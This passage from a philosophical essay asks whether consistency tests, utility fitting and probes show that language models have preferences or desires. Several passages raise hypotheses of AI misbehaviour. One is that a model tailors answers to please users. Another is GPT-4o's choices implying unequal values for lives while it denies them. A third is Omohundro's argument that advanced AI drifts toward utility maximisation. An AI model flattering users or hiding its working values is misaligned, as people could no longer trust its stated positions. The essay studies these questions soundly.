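No model's answers fit a ranking perfectly, and the exceptions might be random errors or signs of something else. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests which they are using a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. Suppose an agent chooses tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over water 80% of the time. The condition requires it to choose tea over water at least 80% of the time, because its preference for tea over water should be at least as clear as either of the other two. An agent with a single ranking always meets this condition if the same kind of random noise affects every option.

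The paper found significant violations in every model and every set of questions it examined, including questions from the Moral Machine, which asks whom a self-driving car should spare. It concludes that no single ranking with this kind of noise can explain the answers, and that a mixture of several rankings predicts them better, which would make the models similar to the drinker with three moods.

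This is good evidence against uniform noise, but it doesn't rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets the utilities of some outcomes vary more than others. Suppose coffee's utility has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, while tea's stays very close to 1 and water's very close to 0. The agent will choose coffee over tea about 60% of the time, tea over water nearly always, and coffee over water only about 69% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity, even though the average utilities rank coffee first, tea second and water last. To decide whether the agent has one ranking with uneven noise or several rankings, we would have to compare how well each model predicts new answers.

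Whether a model counts as having one ranking also depends on how often its answers must follow that ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test in which models choose which of two moral principles, from a set of seven, it is worse to violate. A model passes if there is a ranking of the seven principles that its answers follow with at least a certain probability on every pair. If the experimenter sets that probability at 0.5, a model can go against its supposed values nearly half the time and still pass.

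### Prompts and outcomes

GPT-3.5 divided its points differently depending on how the prompt expressed the prices. This was inconsistent only if we count the bundles as the options. If we counted each wording of a bundle as a separate option, its choices would not be inconsistent, but splitting options this way also turned the twitching robot into a maximiser. For the test to show anything, the options have to be the outcomes that the prompts describe.

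Mazeika and colleagues treat the outcomes as the options, and average over both orders of presentation so that a habit of choosing the first option doesn't affect the ranking. But averaging can hide how much of the behaviour comes from that habit. A model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all 500 outcomes, and universal indifference is transitive. Mazeika and colleagues would notice this case because they also measure how decisive each model is. A model that answered "A" whenever two outcomes were fairly close would be harder to notice. Its averages would look like a sensible ranking with some ties, even if most of its individual answers depended on the order of presentation.

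Other work has found that models' responses depend heavily on presentation. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell examined surveys that claim to measure the cultural values of language models. They found that the answers were unstable across formats, that a model's agreement with a culture on some issues did not predict its agreement on others, and that telling a model to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models can be coherent about the economic content of their options and still be affected by economically irrelevant features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of revealed-preference tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

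These findings don't show that language models lack preferences, since people's choices also change with the wording. But they do limit what a utility function can explain. If a ranking fits a model's answers in only one question format, it is little help in predicting what the model will do in other circumstances. Experimenters could check this by fitting utilities to answers in one format and using them to predict answers in another. This would be a harder test than predicting more answers in the same format, and passing it would be better evidence that the model is responding to the outcomes.

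### Answers without consequences

Mazeika and colleagues mostly studied stated preferences. A model that chooses the pet parrot doesn't receive it, and GPT-3.5 never received any meat or tomatoes. We learn more from whether a person gives up her holiday to help a neighbour than from her saying that she would.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The ranking therefore carries over to some extent from questions with two answers to open ones, but both test only what a model says.

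Mazeika and colleagues' best-known result shows how hard it is to interpret answers that have no consequences. They fitted curves to GPT-4o's choices between outcomes involving different numbers of lives, and calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They take this rate to reveal the model's implicit values, though they note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. But the denial is also the model's output, and neither it nor the choices affected anyone's life. The consistency of the choices is no reason to think that they, rather than the denial, show how GPT-4o would allocate ambulances.

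*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities, used the resulting rankings in experiments on behaviour, and reports a gap between the rankings and the behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat the utilities as desires, because if an agent wants something, the prospect of getting it should usually affect what the agent does. Experimenters could test for this as they did with the rats and the sugar pellets. For example, they could tell a language model that completing a task would bring about an outcome it ranks highly, and see whether it does the task more thoroughly. If its work never changes, the ranking may describe only how it answers questions about preferences.

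### Why consistency might increase with scale

Consistent answers could come from the training text. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and suggest that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Nearly everyone who writes about money prefers more of it, and nearly everyone who writes about disease prefers a cure. A program that predicts text well should reproduce these preferences even if it has none of its own. Individual writers' inconsistencies may also partly cancel out, as they do among Becker's random households. Improving the program's predictions could then make its answers more consistent.

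Learning preferences from other people's words doesn't make the preferences less real, and children learn many of theirs that way. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, so training a model only to predict the next word doesn't prevent it from acquiring such representations. They also note that much of human cognition is pattern recognition. These are good replies to the claim that a system trained on text can't have a mind. But if training on text would produce consistent answers whether or not the model had desires, consistency is still weak evidence that it has them.

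Another explanation is that inconsistency puts an agent at a disadvantage. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will tend to become maximisers of expected utility, because a system with inconsistent preferences wastes its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on the risks of AI, similarly argues that agents that can't be described as maximising expected utility will sometimes act in ways that are worse by their own standards, like the drinker who paid thirty cents to get her own tea back. Others could exploit these weaknesses, so we should expect powerful systems not to have them.

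The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that any theorem establishes this. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), he argues that an agent can avoid exploitation without having complete preferences. The drinker from earlier prefers lemon water to plain water but has no preference between either and coffee. If she swaps lemon water for coffee, and then coffee for plain water, she ends up with something worse than she started with. She can prevent this by never choosing an option she ranks below one she has already turned down. She may still swap lemon water for coffee, but she will then refuse the plain water.

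An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this exploitation by following Thornley's rule, but it has to remember what it has turned down. A language model that starts each conversation with no memory of the others could follow the rule only within a single conversation. It is also unclear whether chatbot training penalizes exploitable preferences, since chatbots don't pay to swap one option for another.

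If training pushes capable systems towards consistency, as natural selection did with the beetles, the judge should expect consistent choices whether or not the systems have beliefs and desires. Passing a test of consistency would then hardly change the probability that a system has them.

### What the models store

Experimenters can look inside a language model far more easily than inside a monkey. As the model processes a description of an outcome, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs called *linear probes* to predict the average and variance of an outcome's utility from weighted sums of these numbers. The probes were more accurate in larger models, and in the largest model they predicted its choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices.

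The activations therefore contain enough information to work out the ranking, but the model may not use that information to choose. If its activations capture how sweet and how strong each drink is, we could probably train a probe to predict Anna's ranking from them, even if the model ranked the drinks quite differently. The probe would combine facts about the drinks in a way that the model doesn't. The first experiments on monkeys' neurons had the same problem, which researchers later addressed by stimulating the part of the brain containing those neurons.

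Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) did something similar in an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe. They trained a small language model on lists of moves in the game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes on the model's activations, they could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When they changed the activations to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that position. This is good evidence that the model was using a representation of the board.

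A comparable experiment on preferences would raise only the parrot's stored value and check whether the model then chose the parrot more often over everything else. Probes alone can't show whether changing the stored value changes the choice. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities by retraining it to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, and the effect extended to scenarios outside the retraining, so the model's preferences are not just a list of separate answers. But retraining alters many parts of a model at once, so it doesn't show that any one of them stores a ranking.

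Before replying, a language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* takes a more direct approach and interprets the scores for the labels on a menu as utilities. These scores help to cause the choice. But a model also scores the labels when someone asks which of two numbers is larger, and a higher score for the right answer doesn't mean that the model wants that number. The scores show how the model selects a reply, which may or may not involve anything like a desire.

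### Model, conversation or character

The theory behind these tests assumes that one agent makes all the choices. That agent is usually obvious with a worm or a shopper, but with a language model, the ranking might belong to the model itself, to a single conversation, or to a character the model is playing.

Slightly changing a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One reply they discuss is that each conversation produces a different agent. On this view, asking a model to play chess produces an agent that wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while another conversation with the same model can produce one that wants to write a good poem.

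If this reply is right and every conversation is a separate agent, then each agent tested by Mazeika and colleagues made only one choice, because they sampled each of a model's answers independently. No agent made enough choices to be transitive or intransitive. The ranking would describe a population of short-lived agents, just as the GARP test on worms described an average and not any single worm. To test one such agent, experimenters would have to ask all the questions in one conversation, where the model might adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones.

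Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the opposite reply, that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. The fitted utilities would then reflect what the model expects users to want to hear, and the ranking would not include its own desire. This is possible, but the hypothesis needs an independent account of what pleases users. Otherwise it can explain any answer, much as a suitable reward function can explain anything Freya does.

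The third possibility is that the preferences belong to a character the model is playing. To compare models with politicians, Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. One model thus produced several conflicting political outlooks. We wouldn't conclude that it wants everything each politician wants. When the prompt names no character, the model usually answers as a helpful assistant, which may be another character. The consistency of its answers doesn't help us decide whether it is, because a good actor also keeps a character's preferences consistent.

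The philosopher Christian List argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that agency belongs to an AI system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it, just as we attribute choices to a person and not to her brain. His view rules out the hardware as the agent, but it doesn't settle whether the agent is the model, the conversation or the character, which all run on the same hardware. We could make some progress by asking which description predicts the most. It is reasonable to attribute a preference to the model if it shows up whatever role the prompt assigns, but a preference that disappears when the role changes probably belongs to the role.

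### What philosophers conclude

Philosophers who think that AI systems have beliefs and desires seldom rely on consistency tests. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini base their argument on the language agents that Park and colleagues (2023) placed in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent has a file of its observations, goals and plans, and uses a language model to decide what to do next. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there, and used their suggestions in its plans.

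Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that we could hardly explain what all these conversations had in common without mentioning the goal of a party. A sentence in the agent's file also plays much of the role of a desire, because the program uses it to decide what to do. They discuss Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something partly consists in being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. On that view, an agent that was not conscious could be at most a borderline believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the agents in Smallville have beliefs and desires on most other views.

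The party is better evidence than a ranking of 500 outcomes, because the same goal guided many different actions over time and the agent adapted its plan to what it learned. Recent coding agents do this on a larger scale. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that these agents break a task into parts, write and test code, and change their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein also raise three doubts: the goal comes from the user's instructions, each session usually begins without memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of habits instead of a unified set of desires. They conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough for them to have beliefs and desires. The first doubt seems the weakest to me, because an employee can want to finish a job that someone else gave her.

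List is more confident that many AI systems are intentional agents, which act on beliefs and desires. Like Dennett, he asks whether we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent. But he regards a good explanation as evidence of agency, not as what makes the system an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability. He also thinks that describing a system's algorithm doesn't rule out explaining its behavior this way, just as describing someone's neurons doesn't rule out explaining her vote by her reasons.

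List also says that for a system to control its actions, its goals must make a difference to what it does. It would not have acted as it did without those goals, and with them it would still act that way in similar circumstances. GPT-3.5's purchases seem to fail the second condition, since they changed when only the wording of the prices changed. An agent that keeps working towards a party through dozens of conversations does better on this test. The ability to succeed at many unforeseen goals would be even better evidence. The world-model theorem lets us recover a model of the environment from that ability.

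*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald 2024) discusses the opposing view, bibliotechnism, which treats a language model as a technology for passing on what people have written, with no beliefs or desires. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him because its author did, and Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences from a language model can inherit their meaning from human text. But a model can also invent a name for something it has just made up, which is a puzzle for bibliotechnism because no earlier text used that name for that thing. If the model intended to refer to the thing, that would explain how the name refers to it. An interpretationist can accept this explanation, though Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism also allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

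Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have any meaning. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what she intends. They argue that language models can't plausibly have the right intentions, because of how they process information and because they learn only from text. Someone might reply that a model uses "bat" to mean whatever other speakers mean by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that people rarely use ambiguous words in this way. Sita might do so if she were repeating a remark she had overheard without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant.

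This argument can't show a neutral judge that language models lack desires, because the claim that they lack intentions is very close to what the judge is trying to decide. Models that learn from images as well as text also weaken one of the reasons for that claim. But the argument does raise a problem for the tests. If a model's words mean nothing, its answer "A" isn't a statement that it would prefer the parrot. An experimenter could still treat the answer as behaviour, like the bend of a worm's head, which doesn't mean anything either. The worm, however, got the food on the side it bent its head towards, whereas nothing happened to the model after it produced the letter.
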